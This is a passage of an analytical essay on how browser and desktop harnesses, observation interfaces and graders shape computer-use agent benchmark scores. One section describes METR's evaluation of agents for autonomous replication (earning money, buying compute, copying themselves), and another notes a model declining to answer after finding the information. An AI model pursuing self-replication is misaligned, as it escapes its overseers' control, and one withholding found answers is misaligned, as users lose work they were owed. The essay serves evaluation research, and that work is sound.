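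The re-score also changes how much GPT-5.4 appears to improve on GPT-5.3-Codex. Its lead is 10.3 points with the February score and 1 point with the March score.

The footnote leaves out most of what you would need to interpret the increase. OpenAI doesn't report the size of the screens, how much the earlier set-up shrank them, how many times it ran each test, whether it also changed the prompt or the step limit, or which tasks went from failure to success. Sharper pictures help a model read small text and recognise icons as well as click on them, so the increase can't be attributed to more accurate clicking alone. OpenAI says that early testing with API users showed strong gains in "localization ability, image understanding, and click accuracy", but gives no figures.

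GPT-5.2's score rose from 37.9% with the old image setting to 47.3%, and the new figure has no footnote. GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose by almost the same amount, so my best guess is that OpenAI re-ran GPT-5.2 with the new image setting, but OpenAI doesn't confirm this. If some other change to the harness raised GPT-5.2's score, that change might also explain part of GPT-5.3-Codex's increase.

Keeping the original resolution has limits too. OpenAI's "original" setting accepts up to 10.24 million pixels, and its "high" setting accepts up to 2.56 million, with no side longer than 2,048 pixels. A 2,560 by 1,440 screenshot fits within the "original" limit but has to shrink to 2,048 by 1,152 for "high", which reduces a 12-pixel icon to about 10 pixels. The largest ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots have 14.7 million pixels, which exceeds both limits.

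For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's guide recommends a different action interface, in which the model writes code that operates the browser or desktop. One piece of code can combine several actions or repeat them in a loop. A test that accepts only single mouse and keyboard commands would leave out the method OpenAI recommends.

### Taking away the mouse

*A11y-CUA Dataset*, a paper from the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, shows what can happen when the action interface gets worse and the screenshots stay the same. To test whether computer-use agents could work the way blind and low-vision people do, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 everyday Windows tasks, such as putting a frying pan in an online shopping cart or making a chart in Excel, and ran two models on them under three conditions. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks.

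| Condition | Step limit | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse and keyboard, whole screen | 50 | 47 (78.3%) | 12 (20.0%) |
| Keyboard only, whole screen | 100 | 25 (41.7%) | 0 |
| Mouse and keyboard, 150% magnifier | 100 | 17 (28.3%) | 0 |

Claude completed 22 fewer tasks without the mouse, even though it had twice as many steps. The paper calls the keyboard-only version a screen-reader agent, which is a little misleading. A screen reader was running, but the agent couldn't use its output and had no accessibility tree. It saw the same kind of screenshots as the version with a mouse, and its prompt told it to help a blind user and to use only keystrokes. The result therefore reflects the commands available to the agent and doesn't show how well Claude would do with a screen reader's text.

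Most of the tasks can be done without a mouse. Eight blind and low-vision participants completed about 85% of them with the keyboard, though they had the screen reader's speech to guide them.

Claude completed 10 of 12 web tasks with the mouse and 6 with the keyboard. On media tasks, such as changing a video's speed, it completed 8 or 10 of 12 with the mouse (the paper gives both figures) and 1 with the keyboard. After a dialog opened, the keyboard agent often lost track of which window was active and kept typing into the wrong one. A mouse user rarely has this problem, because clicking in a window also selects it.

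Other failures had nothing to do with the mouse, so a better way of pointing wouldn't fix them. In all three conditions, agents often completed every step except the last. For example, they changed a setting but never pressed Apply.

At 150%, the magnifier enlarged targets, which should have made them easier to hit, but it showed the agent only about 44% of the screen at once. The control it needed was often just outside the view, and Claude sometimes couldn't work out which way to move. The size of this effect is unclear because the paper's results are inconsistent. The overall figure of 28.3% corresponds to 17 tasks, but according to the text, the agent completed only one web task and one workflow task. Both figures are lower than the keyboard-only result.

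Qwen's two zeros have different causes. With only the keyboard, it kept pressing Alt+Tab to look for the program it needed. This was a mistake about how Windows works, because Alt+Tab switches between open windows and every run began with all programs closed. With the magnifier, Qwen gave coordinates for the full screen instead of the magnified view, so its clicks landed in the wrong places. A harness that converted between the two might have made some of those runs succeed, but the researchers didn't test one, so the second zero is poor evidence that Qwen can't understand a magnified screen.

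## Comparisons of published scores

Controlled experiments on interfaces are rare, and most readers learn about browsing agents from release pages and leaderboards. The scores there are newer and far more numerous than those from controlled experiments. But each score usually comes from one model in one harness, so comparing two of them rarely isolates the effect of the interface.

### GPT-5.4's two browser scores

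When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it stated the observation interface for each of two browser scores. The model completed 67.3% of tasks on WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena, using both the DOM and screenshots, and 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web using screenshots alone. Because the two benchmarks contain different tasks, the 25.5-point difference does not show that using the DOM lowered the model's score.

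| Benchmark | DOM and screenshots | Screenshots alone |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Verified | 67.3% | – |
| Online-Mind2Web | – | 92.8% |

Estimating the effect of the interface requires two scores from the same row. These two come from different rows, which differ in almost everything. The WebArena sites are self-hosted, while the Online-Mind2Web tasks run on 136 popular live websites. One benchmark's tasks may simply be easier than the other's.

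Benchmarks also differ in how they judge success. Evaluators can check a self-hosted shop's database to see whether an order went through. They can't do that on a live site, so a person or another model usually judges a record of the run. The automatic grader in *WebVoyager* disagreed with people about 15% of the time, which is enough to move a score by several points.

GPT-5.4's gains over its baselines are also hard to interpret. On WebArena-Verified, it scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.2, which scored 65.4%. If the benchmark has the original 812 tasks, that difference is smaller than its standard error of about 2.3 points. On Online-Mind2Web, OpenAI compared GPT-5.4 with the Agent Mode of its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which scored 70.9%. Agent Mode is a finished product with its own harness, so the 22-point gain may come from the model, the harness or both.

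The 92.8% is still informative on its own, as a lower bound. If the judging was sound, GPT-5.4 can complete about nine in ten of these tasks without reading any page code, which is good evidence against the claim that language models need the DOM to browse.

### The same models in two browser harnesses

Princeton's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) offers a much better comparison. It tests seven models on the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks in two harnesses, Browser-Use and SeeAct. It tests three of the models at two reasoning settings, which makes ten pairs of runs. The table shows the success rate and total cost of each run.

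| Model and reasoning setting | Browser-Use | SeeAct | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium | 32.0% ($736) | 42.3% ($171) | +31 |
| o3, medium | 29.0% ($372) | 39.0% ($259) | +30 |
| o4-mini, high | 20.0% ($298) | 32.0% ($229) | +36 |
| o4-mini, low | 18.3% ($201) | 31.7% ($162) | +40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.3% ($237) | 30.3% ($271) | −18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, high | 39.3% ($1,610) | 36.7% ($326) | −8 |
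| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% ($1,577) | 36.7% ($246) | −10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 39.3% ($1,152) | 30.3% ($368) | −27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.3% ($926) | 28.3% ($292) | −30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.0% ($9) | 26.7% ($5) | −7 |

GPT-5 ranks first of the ten configurations with SeeAct but sixth with Browser-Use, behind GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet at its ordinary setting beats GPT-5 by 6 points with Browser-Use and trails it by 14 with SeeAct. If we take the better of each configuration's two scores, the top six all fall between 38% and 42%, too close to rank.

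Each figure comes from a single run on sites that may have changed between runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error of a difference would be about 4 points, or 12 tasks, so the small changes for Sonnet 4 and Gemini could be due to chance, but the larger ones probably aren't. Six pairs of runs in the table differ only in the reasoning setting, and the scores within each pair differ by at most 6 tasks. Changing the harness changed the scores of seven of the ten configurations by at least 18 tasks.

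Kapoor and colleagues conclude that Claude models do better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models with SeeAct. GPT-4.1 is an exception, since it solved 18 fewer tasks with SeeAct. Unlike GPT-4.1, the OpenAI models that gained are all reasoning models, so every row fits the pattern that OpenAI's reasoning models did better with SeeAct and all other models did better with Browser-Use. That pattern is based on three models, and I wouldn't expect it to hold for others without a test.

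A software fault could produce the same pattern. Kapoor and colleagues report that OpenAI broke several harnesses when it removed a parameter for o3 and o4-mini, and that a library they used did not support reasoning for GPT-5 at first. They fixed these problems, but a remaining fault of this kind would lower exactly the scores that look low. However, o3 and GPT-5 took the top two places on AssistantBench, another web benchmark, where every model used Browser-Use, so whatever lowers their Browser-Use scores on Online-Mind2Web doesn't stop them from using it well there.

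The two harnesses in the table differ in more than whether they give the model text or screenshots. Kapoor and colleagues describe SeeAct as a vision-based agent that analyses screenshots and Browser-Use as an automation framework built on Playwright. They also ran DeepSeek V3, which accepts only text, in Browser-Use, where it scored 32.3%, about the same as GPT-5. But SeeAct also uses text, since the best automatic version that Zheng and colleagues tested found elements by reading HTML. The harnesses' prompts, tools and control logic differ too, and any of these could account for a 10-point gap.

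Differences other than the observation interface can also change scores a lot. On 50 software-repair tasks, o4-mini at its high setting solved 25 with a specialised harness and 1 with a general-purpose one. The tasks involved no web pages, so the gap can't be due to whether the agent saw pages as text or as pictures.

A harness can lower a score by giving bad instructions. In AssistantBench, the agent is supposed to return a blank answer if it can't find the information, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer and mark the task as unsuccessful. Some models therefore put an explanation in the answer field, which lowered their accuracy. The benchmark's instructions also said not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer after finding the right information. Its score of 7.3% on these tasks is a poor measure of how well it can search the web.

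The reported costs are less reliable than the scores. According to a notice dated 5 October 2026 on *Online Mind2Web*, the leaderboard's public page for this benchmark, the software counted some model responses twice, which doubled the reported costs of the affected models. The page doesn't identify those models. SeeAct was cheaper in nine of the ten pairs, but in four of those Browser-Use cost less than twice as much, so correcting only the Browser-Use cost could reverse the order. In the other five, SeeAct would still be cheaper after such a correction. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 10 more tasks with Browser-Use than with SeeAct, but at 6.4 times the cost, and even half that ratio would be a large increase for ten tasks.

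Cost may also explain why paired results like these are scarce. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online-Mind2Web because they expected doing so to cost about $20,000.

### Screenshots against a command line on a Mac

The largest gap is on desktop tasks. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has 169 macOS tasks, more than a third of them adapted from an earlier benchmark. Each has four variants, and models were run on all 676 with a limit of 50 steps. A plain harness gives the model screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. AgentS3 divides the work among several agents. OpenClaw runs inside the Mac and gives the model a command line, Apple's scripting language and a library of skills, which are prewritten instructions for common tasks.

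| Model | Plain harness | AgentS3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 66.9% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.4% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.2% | 54.3% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 21.3% | 37.4% | 33.7% |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude by 19 points with screenshots, but Claude leads by 13 in OpenClaw. Even with four attempts per task, Claude solved only 48.5% of the tasks at least once in the plain screenshot harness, well below its single-attempt score in OpenClaw.

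The gap is even larger in one part of the benchmark. For tasks that span several applications, Fu and colleagues also scored sub-goals, such as whether the agent had changed a system setting correctly. Claude passed none of the system-setting checks in the plain harness and 60% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.4 passed 90% in the plain harness and 30% in OpenClaw. The percentages suggest that there were only about 20 such checks. Still, an evaluator who used only the plain harness could have reported that Claude was unable to change settings on a Mac, and one who used only OpenClaw would have seriously doubted GPT-5.4's ability to do so.

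These changes can't be a pure effect of observation. Besides reading text instead of pictures, an OpenClaw agent can run commands and follow recipes. The benchmark also suits such an agent, since 22% of the tasks involve only the command line and another 60% mix it with the graphical interface. Fu and colleagues conclude that the skill library drives most of OpenClaw's advantage. To support this, they compared tasks that match a skill with tasks that don't:

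| Model and tasks | Plain harness | AgentS3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, matching skill | 55.9% | 84.3% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no skill | 16.2% | 48.8% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4, matching skill | 67.6% | 72.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.4, no skill | 45.6% | 41.9% | 33.8% |

OpenClaw's skills explain GPT-5.4's gains, since its score rose by 10 points where a skill existed and fell by 12 where none did. They explain little of Claude's gain. OpenClaw's lead over the plain harness was 33.5 points with a matching skill and still 29.4 points without one. AgentS3, which has no skill library, gave Claude four fifths of the overall gain that OpenClaw did. The skills do seem to explain the much smaller gap between Claude's scores in OpenClaw and AgentS3.

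Fu and colleagues also found that, on tasks without a skill, five of eight models did worse with OpenClaw than with the plain harness. Two of the five were InternVL models that couldn't produce commands in OpenClaw's format and completed no tasks, and a third was behind by only 0.6 points. Help Net Security's news article *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* simplified this further and reported that OpenClaw "lost its edge completely" on tasks without a recipe. That is wrong for Claude and Gemini. OpenClaw kept a lead with both, and its lead with Gemini was 29 points.

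Even in the plain harness, which has no skills, Claude scored 40 points higher on the tasks that match a skill. Those tasks are evidently easier, at least for Claude, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of the skills. A cleaner experiment would run the same tasks again in OpenClaw with the skills removed.

Without any skills, Claude scored almost 28 points higher with AgentS3 than with the plain harness, which Fu and colleagues attribute to cooperation between agents. But they also class AgentS3 as a hybrid with a wider range of actions than the plain harness, so the extra actions may explain some of the gain. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) is designed to test the action interface more directly. Each of its 440 tasks, in 18 applications including Chrome, has the same goal, starting state and final checks whether the agent works through the screen or the command line.

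### Harnesses that mix code, text and pictures

All these comparisons assume that each run uses one interface, which is less and less true. For example, in a harness that lets the model write code, the model can switch between page code and screenshots within a run. OpenAI explicitly trained GPT-5.4 to work this way, according to its developer guide *Computer use*.

On the invented page with the cookie notice, a model in such a harness might write:

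```js
await page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Accept' }).click();
await page.getByLabel('Email address').fill('ann@example.org');
await page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Save' }).click();
display(await page.screenshot());
```

The first three lines find elements by the roles and labels that an accessibility tree also contains. The last line returns a screenshot, which the model can use to check that the profile was saved. An evaluator would have trouble classifying this run as either text-based or screenshot-based.

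In the earlier notation, the harness fixed the observation function, so that oₜ₊₁ = Ω(sₜ₊₁). In a mixed harness, the observation also depends on what the model requested, so that oₜ₊₁ = Ω(sₜ₊₁, aₜ). This changes whether some failures should be attributed to the harness or the model. A model that could read only the tree could not see the red dot beside the overdue invoice. If it could have requested a screenshot and didn't, the failure is evidence about its judgement, provided that the harness made clear that screenshots were available.

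In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how models use an interface that lets them choose among code, accessibility data, and screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. They tested four models on 360 tasks from the original OSWorld and compared their interface, built at Microsoft Research, with CUA Driver, an open-source interface that offers the same three channels.

| Model | CUA Driver | Hybrid interface | Accessibility share of desktop calls |
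|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.3% | 65.6% | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 67.9% | 74.7% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.7% | 67.6% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.7% | 71.6% | 6% |

The last column covers calls in the hybrid interface, excluding code. Given the same options, GPT-5.4 worked mainly through accessibility data, while Claude worked almost entirely through screenshots and the mouse. The harness's name is therefore no longer enough to identify which interface a model used, and you would have to count the calls in the logs.

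On about 30% of the tasks where GPT-5.4, Grok and Gemini used the visual channel, they used it only to observe the page and acted through accessibility data. In one run, the agent used a screenshot to confirm a value that the accessibility feedback had left out, then went back to acting through accessibility data.

Small design choices matter even when the channels are the same. Gemini gained 13 points from the hybrid interface and overtook GPT-5.4, and Grok replaced Claude at the top. The ranking between models is rough, because each ran in its own company's coding harness and Claude ran at a low reasoning setting. But Wang and colleagues kept those conditions fixed for each model when they switched interfaces. Much of their design deals with timing. For example, the interface checks just before each click that the layout still matches the last screenshot, and blocks the click if it doesn't.

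Removing one channel at a time shows how well the others can replace it. GPT-5.4 scored 65.6% with all channels, 66.1% without the visual channel, and 62.8% without the accessibility channel. Without the visual channel, it needed 12% more steps. An evaluator who tested only the version without screenshots would still have judged this model's success rate on these tasks correctly. However, the experiment covered only GPT-5.4, the model that relied least on the visual channel, and Claude might have done much worse without it.

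GPT-5.4 also did better when the harness instructions included a short guide to the interface. The share of its accessibility and visual calls with format errors fell from 17% to about 1%, and its score rose from 64.0% to 65.6%.

With code and accessibility data added, GPT-5.4 scored 65.6%, about 9 points below the 75.0% that OpenAI published for the same model with screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI used the revised OSWorld-Verified and the two teams ran different harnesses. Wang and colleagues' own experiment, which held the benchmark version and harness constant, shows no sign that the extra channels hurt performance.

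### What late-2026 announcements disclose

Scores on the newer OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks, can be misread regardless of the interface because the headline score is usually partial credit averaged over tasks. GPT-6 Astra with the hybrid interface earned 72.4% partial credit but fully completed only 32.4% of the tasks. A reader who mistook the partial-credit score for a success rate would think the agent had completed more than twice as many tasks as it did.

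For Claude Opus 5, at least four partial-credit figures on this benchmark are in circulation:

- The official leaderboard has 68.3%, according to Wang and colleagues, who got 72.1% with their own interface.
- TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning*, an article about OpenAI's release, gives 70.2%.
- CometAPI's *Technical Specifications of Claude Fable 5.1*, a reseller's page that reproduces Anthropic's results, gives 75.4%.

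The highest of the four published scores is 7 points above the lowest. In TechRadar's comparison, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by 72.6% to 70.2%, but it would trail if the comparison used Anthropic's figure. The four scores may come from different task sets, harnesses and reasoning settings, and readers can't tell which from the percentages alone.

Wang and colleagues add several warnings to their table of the companies' scores. They leave OpenAI's 72.6% unranked because OpenAI obtained it internally, on a subset of the tasks. For Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3, they list the number of tasks as unspecified. They group all the companies' figures as results of an ordinary computer-use loop, which they say usually means screenshots with mouse and keyboard input.

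OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also uses a browser benchmark, Mind2Web, to report speed. OpenAI updated its Codex harness when it released the model, and claims that the two together complete tasks 1.9 times as fast as the GPT-5.6 Sol set-up. This figure is useful to customers, who get both, but it doesn't show how much faster the model would be in the old harness.

People who repeat a score can easily leave out details about the interface. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists OSWorld scores for seven models from three companies without naming a harness or an observation interface for any of them. Three of the scores are within 0.3 points of one another, which is about one task on a benchmark of this size. By comparison, a new image setting had changed GPT-5.3-Codex's score by 9 points.

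On the November releases, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, but it gives no browser score. Astra's result covered 122 tasks and Claude's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. For a score near 50%, including those nine tasks could shift the result by up to 3.7 points in either direction.

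TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) quotes a score of 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1 from Anthropic's table, but doesn't state the observation interface. Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% in September on OSWorld 2.0. Because both the model and the test version changed, the 11-point rise can't be attributed to the model alone.

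## Failed runs examined one by one

A success rate measures how often an agent fails, but not why. To find out why a run failed, someone has to read its record and decide whether the model, the harness or the benchmark caused the failure.

### Four agents and twelve tasks

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an early set of such case studies in 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. It wanted to know how close language models were to "autonomous replication and adaptation", which means making money, buying computing power and installing copies of themselves without human help. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested this indirectly with 12 tasks that they considered easier than autonomous replication and adaptation itself, such as finding a password in a file system, setting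 up a Bitcoin wallet and installing a language model on a rented server.

They built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 and ran each agent once on every task, for a total of 48 runs. A person supervised each run and judged the outcome. The results table numbers the agents instead of naming them, but descriptions of individual runs show which number refers to which agent.

| Agent | Access to the web | Completed | Partly completed | Not completed |
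|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple | Command line only | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Pre-release GPT-4 | Text browser | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | Text browser | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude 1.3 | Text browser | 2 | 0 | 10 |

The simple agent could download a page from the command line but couldn't click on anything. In the other three, the main agent could delegate browsing by writing an instruction for a second copy of the model, which carried it out in a text browser based on natbot, an open-source project. This browser turned the visible part of a page into text with numbered elements, and the second copy replied with commands to click, type or scroll. The main agent received only the second copy's answer and never saw the page.

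The observation interface also differed between models. The GPT-4 agents saw the current page and a list of their earlier commands, while Claude, which accepted longer inputs, also saw the text of every page it had visited. Kinniment and colleagues mention that this let Claude notice that nothing had changed when it tried to scroll past the end of a page.

One task was to find the number of valid votes in Austria's 2022 presidential election, according to Wikipedia. GPT-4 scrolled down six times and found the figure, 4,056,729. The pre-release version of GPT-4 had the same browser, apart from adjustments for its shorter input limit. It stopped scrolling too soon and decided to wait for the results to come out, although they had been official since October 2022. More scrolling would have revealed the number, which the interface hid at first, so the failure is mainly evidence about the pre-release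 model, though its shorter input limit may have contributed.

Browsing explains only some of the other failures. The three agents with a browser left 29 runs unfinished or only partly finished, and the short descriptions of seven of these mention browsing or scrolling. In four, the agent got stuck in a loop while browsing. In the other three, it went to the wrong page, scrolled too little or made up an answer. Three more runs may have involved the browser, including one in which the agent kept trying to contact a company's support desk.

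Even if a perfect browser had turned these ten failures into successes, the three agents would have completed only 17 of their 36 runs. The count is rough because a one-line description can leave out an earlier problem with the browser. But many of the remaining failures have little to do with web pages. One agent had to count the dogs in a picture and kept running the same broken Python script. Another wrongly concluded that its login details for a phone service were invalid.

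The loops are harder to interpret. Kinniment and colleagues note that looping may be sensitive to small changes in the harness, fine-tuning or temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are. They set the temperature to zero to make runs easier to reproduce, but this may also have made it harder for an agent to break out of a loop.

### When the browser was at fault

In one run, the text browser listed elements that were outside the active window. The agent tried to type into one of them and failed, so the overseer scrolled the page to let the command go through. The agent still did not complete the task and ended up in a loop, clicking the wrong element on a sign-up page.

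The overseer's correction is a small experiment within a single run. Without it, a reader could have blamed the whole failure on the browser. The correction shows that this browser fault wasn't the only obstacle. The browser may still have contributed to the later wrong clicks, because the agent made them in the same browser and nobody tried the sign-up page in a different one.

The overseers also stepped in when a command would have crashed the browser, sending back a message that the browsing task had been unsuccessful. This kept the run going but gave the agent less information than it gets when BrowserGym passes on the text of an error.

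In another run, the agent met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated programs, and the overseer ended the browsing session. The agent tried other approaches and failed. We can't tell from this run whether the agent would have got past the CAPTCHA or what it would have done after that.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from capable of autonomous replication. They thought it highly unlikely that casual users of these models could come close without fine-tuning. They also warned, in bold type, that their evaluations "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model", since other people might fine-tune the model, write better prompts and harnesses, or build tools that make websites easier to use. They were more definite about the browser, saying in an appendix that they were confident a much better one was possible and that their results were not an upper bound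 for browsing.

The browser may also have made the agents look better than they were on one of the 12 test tasks, listing the BBC's most-read articles. The team had used that task, along with three others, to improve the browser. Even so, only one of the three agents with the browser completed it.

The negative conclusion and the warning are compatible. The conclusion covers four agents built with moderate effort, which failed most of a set of tasks meant to be easier than the threshold. A better browser would probably have raised the scores, but the conclusion would have changed only if it had also helped with many problems outside the browser. The warning is about what other people might build from the same models, which these runs didn't test.

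### Browser tools since 2023

Evaluators now rely less on home-made text browsers. Inspect, an open-source framework for testing models maintained by the UK's AI Security Institute, gained a web browser tool in October 2024. Its change log, as reproduced by the package-tracking service Safety CLI, describes a Chromium browser that supports navigation, history, and mouse and keyboard actions. Two releases and one day later, the developers gave the model more explicit examples of how to use the browser. Two evaluations run in the same week could therefore have differed in how well the prompt explained the browser.

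The browser is no longer on the list of built-in tools. In November 2026, UK AISI's *Standard Tools* listed two main ways to reach the web. One is a search tool that runs a query and summarises the results. The other is a computer tool that shows the model screenshots of a desktop and accepts mouse and keyboard actions. The desktop includes Firefox, so an agent can browse, but only through pixel-level computer use. UK AISI's *Tool Basics* explains that evaluators can also connect outside browsing tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

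How fairly the computer tool tests a model also depends on the model's training. AISI notes that the tool works better with models trained for computer use, and recommends particular ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A low score from a model without that training is weak evidence about its ability to plan a task on the web.

By default, Inspect's computer tool sends the model only the most recent screenshot. The agent has no earlier screenshot for comparison, which may make it harder to notice that a click did nothing. In 2023, METR's Claude agent had a history of earlier observations in text form. Evaluators can raise Inspect's limit, but those who keep the default give the agent an interface with little memory, perhaps without realising it.

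AI companies offer their customers richer interfaces. The documentation for Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes 27 default commands that let Claude work with both a page's structure, including its accessibility tree, and screenshots with coordinates. The same model might therefore have the accessibility tree when it works for a customer but only screenshots when an evaluator tests it with Inspect's built-in tools. Readers can't tell from Anthropic's or Inspect's documentation which tools an agent had in a particular safety test, so they have to check the test's own report.

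### 150 runs that benchmarks scored as failures

METR's overseers watched their runs as they happened. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026), a more systematic study, used records that other researchers had published to audit 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently reviewed the reasoning, actions and screenshots of every run. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed. The reviewers first decided whether the agent had really failed.

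| Benchmark | Runs | Real failure | Success scored as failure | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The benchmarks had wrongly counted 23 runs, or 15.3%, as agent failures (95% confidence interval about 10% to 22%). In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the checker rejected its answer. An OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another. Dong and colleagues classed this as a broken task, whereas METR had counted its own CAPTCHA run as an ordinary failure.

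These errors matter for high scores as well as low ones. If 10.7% of an agent's recorded failures are really successes, as in this sample, a score of 60% would rise to about 64% when corrected, and a score of 20% would rise to about 29%. Neither a better model nor a better interface would recover those points, because the checker rejects correct work.

The rates for individual benchmarks are uncertain. If one in ten of WorkArena's failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of 24 would still contain no errors about 8% of the time. The sample also includes no runs scored as successes, so it can't be used to estimate how often the benchmarks pass a failed run.

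### What went wrong first

For the 122 real failures, the reviewers looked for the earliest error that made the run unsuccessful.

| First decisive error | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action that had no effect | 36 | 29.5% |
| Planned in circles without finding an alternative | 20 | 16.4% |
| Violated the task's instructions | 18 | 14.8% |
| Chose the wrong control or coordinates | 9 | 7.4% |
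| Stopped too early | 8 | 6.6% |
| Used invalid arguments or lacked a needed command | 6 | 4.9% |
| Relied on a feature that didn't exist | 5 | 4.1% |
| Checked wrongly or not at all | 4 | 3.3% |
| Lost information from an earlier step | 2 | 1.6% |
| Other or ambiguous | 14 | 11.5% |

Dong and colleagues group these into 48 failures of checking and feedback (39.3%), 43 of planning (35.2%), and 17 of execution and grounding (13.9%). Even if all eight ambiguous runs were execution errors, that group would make up only about a fifth of the total. More accurate clicking would therefore not have fixed the first decisive error in most of these runs.

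This is good evidence against blaming the interface for every failure. A model that ignores a condition in its instructions would probably ignore it with any interface. *Anchor* (2026), which tests agents on business software, supports this view. Agents using screenshots broke the same kinds of business rules as agents using a browser tool, for example by choosing a supplier that couldn't deliver in time. Working from screenshots also made detailed form editing harder.

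But the interface's effect could exceed the 13.9%, because an interface can also cause errors in the other groups. The largest category, repeating an action that had no effect, is the clearest example. In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". If the model could see that message each time, it failed to use the available evidence. If the harness withheld error messages, or withheld earlier pages as in some of Enomoto and colleagues' tests, the model would have had less chance to notice that it was repeating itself.

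A repeated click can also begin as a near miss, when an agent aims at the right button, lands a few pixels outside it and tries again. One reviewer might call this a grounding error, and another a failure to notice that nothing had happened. The choice of label can affect how much of the failure seems fixable. OpenAI's full-resolution setting removed about a quarter of GPT-5.3-Codex's failures, a larger share than the audit's whole execution group. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the models and runs are different, but they are a reason not to treat the audit's categories as estimates of what a better interface could achieve.

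The two language models that reviewed the runs agreed well on whether a run was a real failure, with a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed less on the type of failure, with a kappa of only 0.41. The broad conclusion that planning and checking cause more failures than pointing can still hold despite considerable disagreement, because the gap is large, but the exact order of the categories is less certain.

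The breakdown of causes also depends on the coding scheme. Dong and colleagues assigned each run one cause, while *STAGE-Claw* (2026) allows several. It reports tool failures, such as missing or incomplete entries in a calendar or email program, in 95.4% of unsuccessful runs, and verification failures in 59.2%. The two studies used different tasks, but they also measured different things, since an incomplete calendar entry can be present in nearly every failed run without being the first thing that went wrong.

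### What the log leaves out

A reader can diagnose a run only from what was recorded in its log. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed its verdict on 12 runs and Claude on 13. GPT-5.5 then detected 8 runs that had been wrongly marked as failed, down from 14, and Claude detected 6, down from 10, so some completed tasks evidently looked like failures without the screenshots.

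A screenshot in the log can also mislead, because it shows what was in the browser, which may be more than the agent received. If a text agent clicks a button under a cookie notice, the reviewer can see the notice, but the model may have received only a list of elements without positions. To judge the model fairly, the reviewer needs the text or image that the harness sent it.

The last few screens may not be enough to tell whether a run failed, either. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a model that judges whether other agents have completed their tasks. It classed 431 WebArena runs as failures based on the last five available frames of each, and 381 of these verdicts (88.4%) matched the benchmark's labels. The researchers then had the model explore further and kept only the 212 failures it confirmed, of which 195 (92.0%) matched. This step removed 33 verdicts that disagreed with the labels, but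 also 186 that agreed. WebArena's labels contain errors, so the real accuracy could be higher or lower.

Sometimes the record of a failed run is not enough to diagnose it. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reviews 50 unsuccessful runs on WebArena-Verified and attributes nine to the interface or to the parser, the part of a harness that turns the model's reply into a command. For 37 others, the available labels were too coarse to show what kind of mistake the agent made, and the records of the last four were insufficient. Someone who reported only the nine clear cases could claim that every diagnosed failure came from the harness.

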